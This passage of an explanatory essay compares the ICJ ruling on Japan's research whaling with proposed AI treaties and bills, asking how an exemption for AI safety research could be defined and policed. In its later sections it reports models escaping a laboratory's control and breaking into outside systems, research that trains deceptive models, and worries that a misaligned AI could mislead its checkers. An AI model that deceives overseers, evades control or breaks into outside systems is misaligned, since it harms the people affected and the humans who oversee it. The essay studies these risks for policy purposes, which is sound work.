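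Yusuf also objected that the reasonableness test appears nowhere in the convention. He would have applied Article VIII, paragraph 30 of the Schedule and the IWC's guidelines, and left the quality of the design to the Scientific Committee. The committee had advised against a South Korean proposal in 1987 and criticised a Soviet one in 1990, but it had not recommended against JARPA II. It had also recommended using data from both Japanese programmes in its models of the minke population. That recommendation is good evidence that the killing produced useful data, but not that Japan needed to kill 850 whales a year. The committee's failure to oppose the plan is weaker evidence, because it rarely adopted a majority view when its members disagreed.

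He did not side entirely with Japan, however, because he thought the court should have asked whether lethal research still fitted a convention that had moved so far towards conservation. That question might have led to a stricter limit on all research whaling, including programmes with excellent designs.

The other dissenters mostly objected to how the court had treated Japan's evidence. *Dissenting opinion of Judge Abraham* (2014) argued that the words "for purposes of" require judges to examine a government's aims, and that the majority had presumed against Japan. Abraham would have ruled against the programme only if its methods clearly did not fit its aims. Owada would have presumed good faith and made Australia prove that the programme was unreasonable. He thought the trade ruling on which the test was based was meant to stop judges from redoing a government's scientific assessment,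 and that the majority had used it to redo Japan's. Mohamed Bennouna pointed out that the moratorium covers commercial whaling, and he did not think JARPA II was run for profit.

The disagreement over the burden of proof probably mattered most. Under the majority's approach, every unexplained number counted against Japan, whereas it would have helped Japan if Australia had carried the whole burden. The majority had a good reason: only Japan knew how it had chosen its targets, and a government that plans to kill 850 whales a year should be able to say why. Owada's worry also has some merit, since honest scientists often make choices from habit or convenience without recording their reasons.

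Several judges in the majority would have handled the case differently, according to the International Court of Justice's summary of their opinions. Dalveer Bhandari wanted the court to declare JARPA II a commercial programme. Hilary Charlesworth, whom Australia had appointed as a judge for this case, thought researchers should kill whales only when their aims made it essential. Xue Hanqin agreed that the permits fell outside Article VIII but regarded the programme as flawed science. She would have let Japan correct it during the Scientific Committee's review, due later in 2014.

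### What the court left undecided

The scientists William de la Mare, Nick Gales and Marc Mangel welcomed the judgment in the journal *Science*, writing that it offered a model for separating scientific questions from other agendas in complicated disputes. All three had worked on Australia's side of the case, two as expert witnesses and one as an adviser. Legal scholars were more doubtful and criticised the court for opposite reasons. Völkerrechtsblog reports that the lawyer Natalie Dobson called the case "a game of musical chairs", in which judges were tempted to take the scientists' seats.

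Gogarty and Lawrence (2017) argue in *The ICJ Whaling Case* that the court should have interpreted "scientific research" directly, with help from independent experts, whom it has the power to appoint. Treaties on the climate and Antarctica also rely on science without defining it, so a ruling on the term's meaning could have helped to settle other disputes. They say the court used a definition while denying that it had one. They also call the court's test circular, because it measures a programme against aims that the government itself has chosen.

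The circularity is a weakness because it makes the test much better at catching a badly explained programme than an excessive but well-documented one. Japan's own table shows how a government might exploit this. If a future plan carefully explained why researchers had to detect a 1% yearly fall in pregnancies within six years, the calculation would require 1,617 whales a year for that question alone. The court had said that it would not judge the importance of a programme's aims, so a judge might have to accept that number if the government had properly considered other methods and the stock could bear the loss.

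A definition might not have solved this, because a wasteful study can still have a clear hypothesis, good methods and peer review. Independent experts might have helped more by telling the court how many whales a competent team would need. But they might also have disagreed, as the Scientific Committee had, leaving the judges to choose between them.

The court also left open whether JARPA had been lawful and whether its data had contributed anything to whale management. It expected governments to consider alternatives to killing whales, but did not hold that they may kill them only when other methods fail. It did not say what catch would have been reasonable for JARPA II's aims, so a government planning another hunt knew that it would have to explain the size of its catch, but not how small the catch had to be.

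## Enforcing the ruling against Japanese whaling

Japan obeyed the court's order at once. It cancelled JARPA II, and in the 2014/15 season its ships went to the Antarctic but killed no whales, according to Mongabay's *Japan to relaunch whale hunts tomorrow, still insists it's for 'research'* (2015). That was the first season without a Japanese catch there since the moratorium took effect.

The order covered only JARPA II. Japan was also running a research hunt in the North Pacific, which the judges had not examined. Japan cut the yearly target there from 380 whales to a little over 200, dropping sperm whales and offshore minke whales. The catch changed much less, from 224 whales in 2013 to 196 in 2014, because crews had already been falling well short of the old target.

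### A plan written around the judgment

Japan submitted a new Antarctic plan in November 2014, less than eight months after the judgment. Under the programme, called NEWREP-A, Japan would kill 333 minke whales a year for twelve years, or 3,996 in all. The programme aimed to improve the biological data used in the IWC's method of setting catch limits and to build models of the Antarctic ecosystem.

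The Government of Japan's *Research Plan for New Scientific Whale Research Program in the Antarctic Ocean* numbers the seven factors the court listed and addresses them in order. The table summarises the responses.

| What the court criticised in JARPA II | What NEWREP-A offered |
|---|---|
| Little study of non-lethal methods | An argument that age data require dead whales, plus trials of skin samples, satellite tags and other methods |
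| Poorly explained sample sizes | A calculation based on the age at which whales mature |
| Too few fin and humpback whales to be useful | No killing of either species |
| Catches far below the target | A backup plan for bad weather and protests |
| No end date | Twelve years, with targets for the first six and then a review |
| Few published results | More papers in outside journals, and data for other scientists |
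| Little cooperation | Closer work with CCAMLR and Japanese research institutes |

Some of these changes were substantial. The new minke target was less than half the old one, and leaving out the larger whales removed the weakest part of JARPA II's design. The promises to publish and cooperate were easy to make, and nobody could check whether Japan would keep them until the hunt was under way.

Japan based the new sample size on the age at sexual maturity, the one research question for which the court had found a real explanation in the old plan. Japan admitted that it had tried to calculate a sample size for the ecosystem aim but had not reached a specific number. It would take the stomach contents it wanted for that work from whales killed for their age data.

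### The expert panel and the need to kill

An expert panel set up through the IWC's Scientific Committee met in Tokyo in February 2015 to review the plan. It agreed that the aims were important and that the catch would not harm the whale stocks. It also accepted that researchers can read a whale's age from its earplugs only if the whale is dead. But it concluded that the proposal "does not demonstrate the need for lethal sampling".

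These findings are consistent, because the research may not need age data even if whales must be killed to get them. The panel's first recommendation was that Japan use simulations to estimate how much better catch limits could be set with more precise biological data. If the improvement were tiny, collecting earplugs would be a poor reason to kill nearly 4,000 whales. The panel made 29 recommendations and wanted Japan to complete them before anyone reached a final conclusion on killing or sample sizes. It thought a gap of two or three years in the data would do no serious harm.

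In its *Proponents' preliminary response to the Report of the Expert Panel*, Japan complained that the panel seemed to want every conceivable non-lethal technique, present or future, ruled out before any whales were killed. Japan thought it reasonable to judge by the methods available now, start the hunt, and keep testing alternatives. It gave priority to five of the panel's recommendations and saw no reason to wait for the rest.

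The panel had asked for a specific list of studies, and it expected a delay of a few years at most. Japan has a point that no one can rule out every future technique, and a rule requiring that would ban lethal research altogether, but the panel's request did not go that far. Japan also required any alternative to a lethal method to supply the same data, in sufficient quantity and quality, and at a reasonable cost. The cost condition favoured killing, because meat sales helped to pay for the voyages.

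The full Scientific Committee considered Japan's extra work in May and June. It agreed that Japan had made substantial progress on several recommendations, but said that nobody could judge the non-lethal methods until the field trials were done. Japan had cut the catch after the court found the old target excessive, but according to the Ministry of Foreign Affairs of Japan's *Main items pointed out by the IWC's Scientific Committee*, the committee also warned that the samples were probably too small to give meaningful results.

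Japan approved the final plan on 27 November 2015, and the fleet left days later. The American government objected in a statement published by NOAA Fisheries that Japan had not answered the reviewers' main concerns. Several committee members and Marc Mangel, Australia's expert witness in the court case, wrote in *Nature correspondence on scientific whaling* that the work had not passed a reasonable standard of peer review.

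### Closing the route back to court

Another lawsuit might have tested whether NEWREP-A met the court's standard. On 6 October 2015, eight weeks before the fleet sailed, Japan changed its declaration accepting the court's jurisdiction to exclude disputes over "research on, or conservation, management or exploitation of, living resources of the sea". States accept this jurisdiction voluntarily and may narrow it, so the change was lawful. After that, Australia could not bring a second case like the first unless Japan agreed.

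*ICJ and Japan*, published by Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, explains that the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea has its own procedures for such disputes, which allow scientific and technical experts to take part. Their participation would address one of Gogarty and Lawrence's criticisms of the whaling judgment, but Japan made the change after losing a case and shortly before starting a similar hunt.

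Other governments could still take legal action. As Legal Planet's *Japan Removes Whaling from ICJ Jurisdiction* (2015) explains, a country can force a dispute under the law of the sea convention into arbitration if the two sides cannot agree on a tribunal. The case would have been harder to argue, because the convention requires states to cooperate on whales through the appropriate international organisations but has no research clause like Article VIII for arbitrators to apply. No government brought such a case against NEWREP-A.

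### New review rules at the IWC

The IWC had meanwhile tried to make the judgment part of its procedures. In a resolution of September 2014, it told its Scientific Committee to assess research hunts using the court's factors. It also asked governments to issue no new permits for a research programme until the committee had reviewed it and the IWC had considered the committee's report and made any recommendations.

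That last step would have made Japan miss the 2015/16 season, because the IWC now met only every two years and would not meet again until October 2016. The resolution was only a request, and Japan, which had voted against it, issued the permits without waiting. By the time the IWC discussed NEWREP-A, the first season was over and the crews had killed 335 whales.

At that meeting 36 governments, a majority of those attending, declared that NEWREP-A was not "for purposes of scientific research" and asked Japan to stop the killing, in a statement published by the New Zealand Ministry of Foreign Affairs and Trade. The fleet killed another 335 whales the following season. The statement was the closest any international body came to applying the court's test to the new programme, but it was a political judgement by governments, many of which had opposed research whaling for decades.

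The IWC then passed a second resolution, by 34 votes to 17, to improve the timing and independence of reviews. It set up a working group to examine the scientists' findings before each IWC meeting. A campaigner quoted in Reuters' *International watchdog votes to tighten rules on scientific whaling* welcomed Japan's role as only an observer but doubted that the group would change anything. Le Roux (2016) reported that the resolution was not binding.

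Japan soon did the same in the North Pacific. It designed a twelve-year programme there around the same seven factors, according to the Institute of Cetacean Research. In February 2017 an expert panel found the case for killing whales inadequate, but Japan issued the permits in June (*Japan's disregards whaling review again*, 2017). The North Pacific catch rose from 153 whales in 2016 to 306 in 2018.

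### The wildlife trade treaty and sei whales

A different treaty, the Convention on International Trade in Endangered Species (CITES), was more effective. It restricts trade in wild animals and plants, and it also covers animals that a ship catches on the high seas, outside any country's waters, and brings home. For the most endangered species, the country where the ship lands must be satisfied that the animal will not be used primarily for commercial purposes. Japan had opted out of these rules for most of the whales it hunted, but not for North Pacific sei whales.

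Japan had killed sei whales in its North Pacific research hunt since 2002, and companies sold the meat. On 2 October 2018 the CITES Standing Committee, which oversees compliance between full meetings, found faults in Japan's certificates and its descriptions of what it was landing. It also decided that landing the meat and blubber broke the rule on commercial use. Two days later Japanese officials said they would revise the programme (Yamaguchi, 2018, *Japan to revise northern Pacific sei whaling program*).

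The research exemption in Article VIII did not protect Japan under CITES, because it exempts research whaling only from the whaling convention's rules. The question under CITES was what would happen to the meat, so the CITES committee did not have to decide whether the science was good or how many whales it required. The committee can also recommend that members suspend wildlife trade with a country that does not comply, a sanction the IWC lacks.

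By the time of the decision, Japan had killed more than 1,600 sei whales under research permits. It killed no more under permit after 2018, but the committee still had to deal with the meat and blubber already in storage. Japan was asked to report on them before the 73rd committee meeting. The pandemic disrupted that meeting, and according to CITES, the committee could not consider the case there.

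### Leaving the convention

In September 2018 the IWC voted 41 to 27 against a Japanese proposal that would have opened the way to commercial catch limits. On 26 December Japan announced that it would leave the IWC. Its withdrawal took effect on 30 June 2019, and commercial whaling began the next day.

Japan was no longer bound by the moratorium and no longer needed a research permit to kill whales. It stopped whaling in the Antarctic and confined the hunt to its own waters, within 200 nautical miles of its coast. Whaling on the high seas would have left it more exposed to a legal challenge. *Scientific Research Whaling* (Satpute, 2025) notes that the law of the sea convention's duty to work through international organisations on whales applies even to countries outside the IWC. That duty also covers coastal waters, but a country has its own rights over marine life there. Staying in its own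 waters also solved Japan's CITES problem, because the rule on landing sei whales covers only animals caught beyond national jurisdiction.

The table gives Japan's catches from the start of JARPA II, calculated from the IWC's list, which runs to 2022. The figures include whales that crews shot but lost. Each Antarctic season appears under the year it began.

| Year | Antarctic | North Pacific minke | Sei | Bryde's | Total |
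|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Before the ruling** | | | | | |
| 2005–13, yearly average | 435 | 165 | 100 | 46 | 748 (with 3 sperm whales) |
| **Between ruling and withdrawal** | | | | | |
| 2014 | 0 | 81 | 90 | 25 | 196 |
| 2015 | 335 | 70 | 90 | 25 | 520 |
| 2016 | 335 | 37 | 90 | 26 | 488 |
| 2017 | 333 | 129 | 134 | 0 | 596 |
| 2018 | 334 | 171 | 135 | 0 | 640 |
| 2019, to June | 0 | 79 | 0 | 0 | 79 |
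| **Commercial whaling** | | | | | |
| 2019, from July | 0 | 44 | 25 | 187 | 256 |
| 2020 | 0 | 95 | 25 | 187 | 307 |
| 2021 | 0 | 91 | 25 | 187 | 303 |
| 2022 | 0 | 58 | 25 | 187 | 270 |

The fleet's catch of each species, sei and Bryde's, stayed the same every year from 2019 to 2022 because the fleet filled Japan's limits for both. Japan says it calculates its limits with the IWC's method, but no outside body has to approve them. In 2023 whalers killed 294 whales. In 2024 the government added fin whales, the second-largest species, with a limit of 59, and the fleet caught 30.

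### How much the ruling changed

Supporters of the judgment can point out that Japan has killed no whales in the Antarctic since early 2019. Its total catch has fallen by more than half, from an average of 748 a year under JARPA II to about 290 in 2020–22. Japan still sends ships to the Antarctic to count whales and take skin samples, so it has found research there worth doing without killing whales.

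The direct effect of the ruling was much smaller. It stopped one season's hunt, and then the crews killed 1,337 minke whales in the next four seasons under NEWREP-A. Their average of 334 a season was about two thirds higher than in the last four seasons of JARPA II, even though NEWREP-A had a smaller and better-explained target. Protesters had disrupted some of those earlier hunts, so the increase does not show that Japan wanted more whales than before.

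The Institute of Cetacean Research attributes the end of NEWREP-A to Japan's withdrawal from the IWC. Japan probably withdrew partly because the Antarctic voyages were expensive, Japanese consumers were eating little whale meat, the IWC had just refused to allow commercial catches, and CITES had made the sei whale hunt much harder to continue. The judgment may also have contributed by making research whaling harder to defend, but there is no good way to measure how much.

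A less favourable reading is that Japan learned from the case to write better plans, then left the whaling convention once even those became too much trouble. The evidence fits the first claim well. NEWREP-A addressed the judgment point by point, but Japan started killing whales before it had answered the reviewers' central question, and it had already blocked the most obvious way to bring it back to court. The programme then ended after four of its twelve years, before the six-year review that was meant to show whether the killing had been worthwhile.

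Japan gave up a good deal by leaving the IWC. It lost its vote and the research exemption, which had been the basis for its Antarctic hunt. In return, it could sell whale meat openly and set its own catch limits, without having to design a study or submit it for review. Japan's departure was better for whales in the Antarctic than in the North Pacific. There, Japan had killed no Bryde's whales in its last two full years of research whaling, but then took 187 a year.

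Japan could still resume whaling in the Antarctic. In 2024 its whaling company put a new factory ship, the *Kangei Maru*, into service. The ship has the range to reach the Southern Ocean, although the company has used it only in Japanese waters.

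## Safety research in current proposals to restrict AI

No country has yet agreed to stop developing more capable AI, so nobody has had to interpret a research exemption for AI as the court did for whaling. The proposals are still drafts and bills. The most detailed is a full treaty text that Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) published in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American non-profit that expects human extinction if anyone uses current methods to build superintelligence, meaning AI much smarter than people at every mental task.

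Under the draft, the United States and China would lead a coalition that halts progress towards superintelligence, possibly for decades. Its authors say the political will for this does not exist today. President Trump told the UN General Assembly in September 2026 that he opposed any "globalist scheme to control" AI, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026).

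### Limits on training

The draft limits training by the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) a run uses. This is a substitute for limiting what a model can do, because nobody can reliably predict that before training it. The table lists the limits in Article IV. Post-training means further training of a finished model to change how it behaves.

| Type of run | Rule |
|---|---|
| Training below 10^22 FLOP | No report or approval |
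| Training from 10^22 to 10^24 FLOP | Advance report with all code and data; written approval from American and Chinese inspectors on site; approved techniques only |
| Training above 10^24 FLOP | Banned, unless the coalition grants an exception |
| Post-training above 10^23 FLOP | Banned, unless the coalition grants an exception |

Sixteen of Nvidia's widely used H100 AI chips cost about $500,000 in 2025. They take around a week to perform 10^22 operations and would need about two years to reach 10^24. Any larger cluster would have to be in a declared facility under continuous monitoring, so a developer could not easily break the training limit in secret.

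Under these rules, safety researchers could train small models without asking permission and keep running existing models, including those too large to train legally under the agreement. They would need an exception to train a new model on the scale of DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model that took about 3 × 10^24 operations to train.

### The exception for safety evaluations

Paragraph 4 of Article IV lets the coalition's technical body grant exceptions for "safety evaluations, self-driving vehicles, medical technology, and other activities deemed safe" by its director-general. An exception can permit a training run above the ban's threshold under the body's supervision. It can also create a presumption of approval for runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP. Each member of the Executive Council, at first only the United States and China, can veto the body's decisions.

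Safety evaluations are a small part of safety research. Evaluators usually run a finished model to see what it can do, which requires no training. The exception would help those who need to retrain a large model to bring out abilities its developer has suppressed. It is less clear that it would help researchers who want to train a large model by a new method they hope will make it safer, because the director-general would have to deem the work safe before the experiment that would test its safety.

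The exception has no cap on the size or number of exempt runs, no expiry date and no definition of a safety evaluation. It does not restrict exempt runs to designated sites, though the rule on chip clusters means any run this large would take place in a declared facility. Another paragraph restricts runs above 10^22 FLOP to an approved list of techniques, and the exception does not mention that list. A researcher with a new training method might therefore need the technical body to approve both the size of the run and the method.

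An American laboratory could not license itself under this arrangement, because China could veto the exception. But either government could also block a useful safety experiment because it distrusted the other's motives or wanted a concession on something else.

An earlier version of the treaty accompanied *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI. Article IV of that version required a two-thirds vote of the Executive Council to grant an exception. Under the newer draft, the technical body acts first, and a council member must object to stop it. This makes exceptions easier to grant, but on a larger council it would also let a single member block one that most of the others supported.

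The two versions also differ on what happens if the treaty's agency does not reply. Under the book's text, a government could go ahead with a reported training run between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP after 30 days without a reply, although the agency could extend that period. The newer draft requires written approval before training starts. A slow agency would have delayed research under either version.

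### Controlled and prohibited research

The draft argues that limits on training would not be enough, because better methods let developers do more with the same computing power. It cites an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of ability falls by two-thirds each year. At that rate, a model that needs 10^24 FLOP today would need only 10^22 in a little over four years, and anyone could train it without telling the coalition. Progress can also come in jumps. According to the same research, the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the computation needed by a factor of about seven.

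Article VIII of the draft therefore restricts research that would "materially advance toward" superintelligence or undermine verification. The restricted subjects include:

- training methods that would significantly raise the abilities of general-purpose AI or greatly reduce the computing power it needs
- ways to train AI across many scattered computers, outside monitored facilities
- better AI chips, and better ways of making them

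A division of the technical body would classify each restricted activity as controlled or prohibited. Governments would have to monitor controlled research and make it available for review, and they would have to prevent prohibited research. Nobody could fund, teach or publish prohibited research.

The article says that research on specific applications, such as drug discovery, is "permitted and encouraged", but it does not mention safety research. Safety work would be restricted only if it advanced AI towards superintelligence. The biological weapons treaty applies nearly the opposite test, because a good purpose can make an activity lawful. If a researcher trying to detect deception by AI models found a way to train equally capable models with a tenth of the computing power, the draft would restrict the method whatever the researcher had intended.

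The earlier version of Article VIII, in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, was stricter than the newer text. It covered any improvement in the capabilities or efficiency of the most advanced models, and all research into kinds of AI other than machine learning. That would have included attempts to build AI on different principles that might make it easier to understand. The newer text covers other kinds of AI only if the work would advance towards superintelligence or weaken verification.

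Many safety researchers would probably attract the inspectors' attention in any case. Article IX allows American and Chinese auditors to work inside organisations whose projects are hard to distinguish from restricted research, and inspectors to interview people in neighbouring fields. The draft argues that this is feasible because there are few people to watch. It counts 2,708 named contributors to six leading models and estimates the total research staff of the top companies at about 5,000. Governments would also set up secure channels for reporting accidental discoveries, which could protect a safety researcher who found and reported a faster way to train AI.

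The draft's suggested conditions for lifting the restrictions include years of successful results in alignment research (work on making AI systems pursue the goals people intend) and a consensus that the field's methods would work on superintelligence. A halt that made this research too hard could therefore become permanent by accident.

*International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) examines how such an agreement might end. None of the earlier treaties Finke surveyed, including the biological weapons treaty, set conditions for ending the whole agreement once it had succeeded. He considers letting an expert council raise the training limit as safety research progresses, but warns that companies with money at stake would try to meet any such condition regardless of its intent. He recommends a fixed period, after which a new organisation would specify when development could safely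 continue.

### American bills

American lawmakers have mostly focused on superintelligence and on recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build more capable successors. On 23 September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar unveiled the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which would permanently ban superintelligence and punish violators with up to 20 years in prison. Stan (2026), in *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators*, reports that the bill would also pause work on systems trained with 10^25 or more operations. The pause would last until a new federal department was fully staffed and had written rules. Companies would then need a charter from the department to build such systems.

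The pause would apply to training runs starting at ten times the size limit in MIRI's draft, so researchers could train considerably larger models without needing an exemption. The sponsors' summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, lists no exemption for safety research. It gives the department one safety task, supervising the removal of dangerous abilities such as defeating a shutdown command, but learning how to remove those abilities would require experiments on systems that have them.

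The bill's treatment of warning signs could cause more trouble. Casar told reporters that the bill bans systems with "superintelligence precursor characteristics", which, according to Roll Call, include the ability to deceive humans or to modify their own functions. Stan describes self-modification more mildly, as a sign the department should watch for. The difference matters because safety researchers sometimes train a model to deceive to test whether their methods detect it. Like the Pentagon's plan to recreate a Russian anthrax strain, this means making a small version of the threat to check a defence. A flat ban on deceptive systems would prohibit this research unless the law made an exception.

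Some safety researchers support the bill anyway. In *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, Cappelletti (2026) quotes one of them, Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe of OpenAI, as saying that "we shouldn't be playing such games" with superintelligence. Cappelletti wrote that the bill was unlikely to pass in a Republican-controlled Congress.

Representative Ro Khanna's plan for a Human Control Over AI Act targets self-improvement more directly. It would ban models that recursively improve themselves, or that change their own goals, containment or shutdown controls, until federal safeguards exist and a new agency approves the activity. *'Civilizational extinction risk': Khanna's Human Control Over AI Act* (Stan, 2026) described the plan in late September from a summary Khanna gave CNBC. Agency approval could serve as a research exemption, since a laboratory could apply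 to study self-improvement under supervision. However, Khanna also wants criminal penalties for employees who disable safeguards. Testers often switch off a model's safeguards to find out what it could do without them, so prosecutors would need a way to tell a test from sabotage.

The *Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), from the Democrat George Whitesides and the Republican Pat Harrigan, bans nothing and so needs no exemption. It sets conditions for agreements under which the National Institute of Standards and Technology tests advanced models before release. A developer that signed one would have to disclose, on request, how much of the research behind the model was done by AI, including an estimate of the work done without human review. The developer would not have to say how much of that research was for safety. Federal testers would have to measure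 how well the model could do AI research by itself.

Whitesides' office presents the bill as a response to a July statement by more than 1,300 employees of AI companies, who asked the government to help develop ways to pace automated AI research (Office of Rep. George Whitesides' *Rep. Whitesides Introduces Bipartisan Bill to Reduce the Risk of Superintelligent AI*). PolicyRisk's *Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act* lists the bill as H.R. 10180, still at the introduction stage.

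State senator Josh Becker and Attorney General Rob Bonta of California went further on 7 December 2026, when they introduced the Keeping Human Control of AI Act. Focal News' *California Bill Would Cap Computing Power for Self-Improving AI* (2026) says the bill would limit the share of computing power that the five fastest-moving laboratories may use for recursive self-improvement. A state office would adjust the cap every quarter. The laboratories would also have to publish monthly reports on how much computing power they used for safety and how much for advancing capabilities, and independent evaluators would check the reports. KTVU's *California senator introduces 'landmark' AI bills* (2026) says Becker's wider package includes a temporary moratorium on self-improving AI.

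The table compares the proposals. Federal bills that have not passed lapse when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and their sponsors will then have to reintroduce them.

| Proposal | Main restriction | Treatment of safety research | Latest stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI draft agreement | No training above 10^24 FLOP; limits on research | Possible exceptions for safety evaluations | Published draft, no government sponsor |
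| Sanders and Casar | Ban on superintelligence; pause from 10^25 operations | No exemption in the sponsors' summary | Unveiled in September 2026 |
| Khanna | Ban on self-improving AI until an agency approves | Could seek agency approval | Planned in September 2026 |
| Monitoring Act | None; disclosure and testing | No exemption needed | Introduced in the House |
| Becker and Bonta | Cap on computing power for self-improvement | Reported separately from capability work | Introduced in December 2026 |

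On 28 September Mark Brakel of the Future of Life Institute, a think tank that campaigns against uncontrolled AI development, urged governments not to wait for legislation and to press companies to limit self-improvement at once, "until the research to make it safe has been done". His statement, *We must pressure AI companies* (2026), attributes the idea to the UN human rights chief, Volker Türk. It does not say whether researchers could use self-improving AI to do the safety research.

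### Whether AI should do the safety research

OpenAI set up a team in 2023 to automate alignment research and later disbanded it. Anthropic's alignment scientists have made the same goal a major part of their work. Supporters of this approach argue that time is short and few people work on alignment, while AI systems could run far more experiments than human researchers can. They propose that a company use models just capable enough to help, have people and other models check the results, and spend much of the extra labour on making the next generation safe. They believe a ban on AI-run research would remove the best tool for solving the problem the ban is meant to address.

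Scher and colleagues concede that such a plan might work if companies were much more careful than they are now, but they call relying on it an "irresponsible gamble" because early systems with human-level abilities may not be good enough to solve alignment quickly, and more capable ones would be more dangerous to build. The plan also requires the AIs doing the research to be trustworthy, or safe to use even if they are not. Scher and colleagues doubt that anyone could be confident of either.

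Their point about trust seems the stronger one. AI does not have to solve the whole problem to be useful, and Whitesides' office says the largest laboratories already use it to run experiments and write code. But somebody has to check the work. A computer can verify a mathematical proof line by line, whoever wrote it, but there is no comparable check on a claim that a new model will behave well in untested situations. A model with bad aims would also have reason to make that claim convincingly. Supporters can answer that much safety research is easier to check. For example, a tool for finding flaws can be tested on planted ones.

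Much of the disagreement is about whether a model capable enough to greatly speed up safety research would itself be dangerous, and how long a halt would last. If governments could hold one for decades, human researchers would have time to work without much help from AI. If a secret project might break it within five years, refusing that help would be riskier. The draft acknowledges that leaders may one day have to weigh the danger of such a project against the danger of building superintelligence themselves.

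Their agreement would let people keep running existing models, so those models could still help with safety research. They wrote it on the assumption that the models of August 2025 were not obviously able to advance superintelligence much by doing research. They warn that once a model can automate a substantial part of AI development, governments will have to control how people run models as well as how they train them. Automated safety research would then need an exemption too.

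### Separating safety from capability

An exemption is easier to police if safety work rarely makes AI more capable. But it has done so several times, and OpenAI's InstructGPT (2022) is probably the clearest example. Its researchers wanted language models to follow instructions and be more truthful, so they trained GPT-3 on human ratings of its answers. People preferred the answers of a trained version with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion. The technique began as alignment research and became a foundation of commercial chatbots.

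This extra training took about 5 × 10^21 FLOP for the largest InstructGPT model, less than 2% of what GPT-3 had originally needed. That is below the reporting threshold in MIRI's draft, so only the restrictions on research could have covered it. The example is limited because the raters were judging how useful the answers were, and the training at first made the models slightly worse on some standard tests of ability.

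Work on understanding models can have the same effect. In 2022 Anthropic researchers described "induction heads", parts of a language model that continue a pattern by finding where it appeared earlier in the text. Stanford researchers then used a small test based on this behaviour to design H3, a different kind of language model. A model combining H3 with the standard design, the transformer, generated text 2.4 times as fast as a comparable transformer. The Anthropic work helped the Stanford researchers see what a replacement for the transformer had to do, though it did not produce the faster model by itself.

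Richard Ren and colleagues looked for overlap more systematically in *Safetywashing* (2024). They combined dozens of language models' scores on standard tests into a single measure of general ability, then checked how closely scores on various safety tests followed it. Scores on TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common misconceptions, had a correlation of about 0.8 with general ability, where 1 is a perfect match. More capable models did not improve in the same way at resisting attempts to talk them out of their safeguards. A laboratory could therefore report progress on some safety tests by building a more capable model. The study is weaker evidence that safety research itself makes models more capable, because a project can improve truthfulness without making a model better at anything else.

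Safety testing can also be dangerous. Bonta's office sued OpenAI in November 2026, alleging that it had failed to secure and monitor tests of its models that summer. He said experimental versions had escaped the company's control and broken into outside systems, including those of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. According to Focal News, OpenAI later acknowledged 79 other incidents in which it lost control of models or they gained access to outside networks. An exemption for evaluations would therefore cover some of the riskiest work a laboratory does, even if that work added nothing to a model's abilities.

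California's proposed monthly reports would require laboratories to distinguish safety research from capability research. Suppose a laboratory uses 30% of its computing power on AI systems that do AI research, and the state caps self-improvement at 20%. If the laboratory can reclassify a third of that research as safety work, it will meet the cap without changing any experiments. The evaluators would have to decide whether the safety label was fair, and for a project like InstructGPT both "safety" and "capability" would have been accurate.

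## Writing and policing an exemption for AI safety research

A laboratory that decides which of its own work counts as safety research is in much the same position as Japan was when it issued its own whaling permits. Anyone drafting an exemption for AI safety research has to settle the same seven matters as the drafters of the older treaties: purpose, amount, place, permission, reporting, checking and the penalty for abuse. Wasil and colleagues drew general lessons for AI from the weapons treaties, chiefly that an agreement needs strong verification and must adapt as technology changes. Scher and colleagues cite precedents for the articles of MIRI's draft agreement. Neither group asks how a research exemption should work, so the lessons below are inferences from the treaty cases except where an author is named.

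### Purpose

The biological treaty's purpose test has survived fifty years of new technology, but outsiders cannot see what a project's purpose is. Critics of the secret American projects had their best argument in the treaty's ban on delivery devices, which arguably applies whatever the purpose. An AI exemption could combine both approaches by permitting otherwise restricted work for safety research while banning a few things regardless of purpose, such as giving a model trained to deceive an open connection to the internet.

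The main objection is that safety research and other AI research are too alike to separate, but some safety research can be separated. *The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025) makes a similar argument about civilian and military AI, calling them "identical technologies with different deployment contexts" and concluding that nobody can restrict one while permitting the other. InstructGPT was both a safety project and a capability project, but testing whether a finished model lies does not change the model. A drafter could therefore exempt specific activities, such as testing finished models and studying their internal workings, and require approval for any safety project that trains a new model.

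MIRI's draft largely avoids the problem of proving intent. Article II presumes that any AI development that breaks the training limits without authorisation is aimed at superintelligence, so a government caught running a secret training project could not excuse it as safety research. The same presumption would apply to a university that broke the limits by miscounting its operations, so the penalties would have to allow for honest mistakes. The exemption itself is weaker because the draft doesn't define "safety evaluations", which could cause as much argument as the undefined "scientific research" in the whaling convention.

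### Amount

A fixed cap on computing weakens over time, while a cap measured in weight keeps most of its force because a tonne of sarin is as deadly now as it was when the chemical treaty took effect in 1997. If the computing needed to reach a given level of ability falls by two-thirds each year, the estimate that Scher and colleagues use, then after *t* years a run of 10^22 FLOP will achieve what takes 10^22 × 3^*t* FLOP today.

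The table shows how quickly this adds up, how far the cap would have to fall to keep the same effect, and how long sixteen H100 chips would take to reach the lowered cap.

| Years from now | What 10^22 FLOP achieves, in today's terms | Cap needed to keep today's effect | Time on 16 chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10^22 | 10^22 | About a week |
| 1 | 3 × 10^22 | 3.3 × 10^21 | 2 days 8 hours |
| 2 | 9 × 10^22 | 1.1 × 10^21 | 19 hours |
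| 3 | 2.7 × 10^23 | 3.7 × 10^20 | 6 hours |
| 4 | 8.1 × 10^23 | 1.2 × 10^20 | 2 hours |

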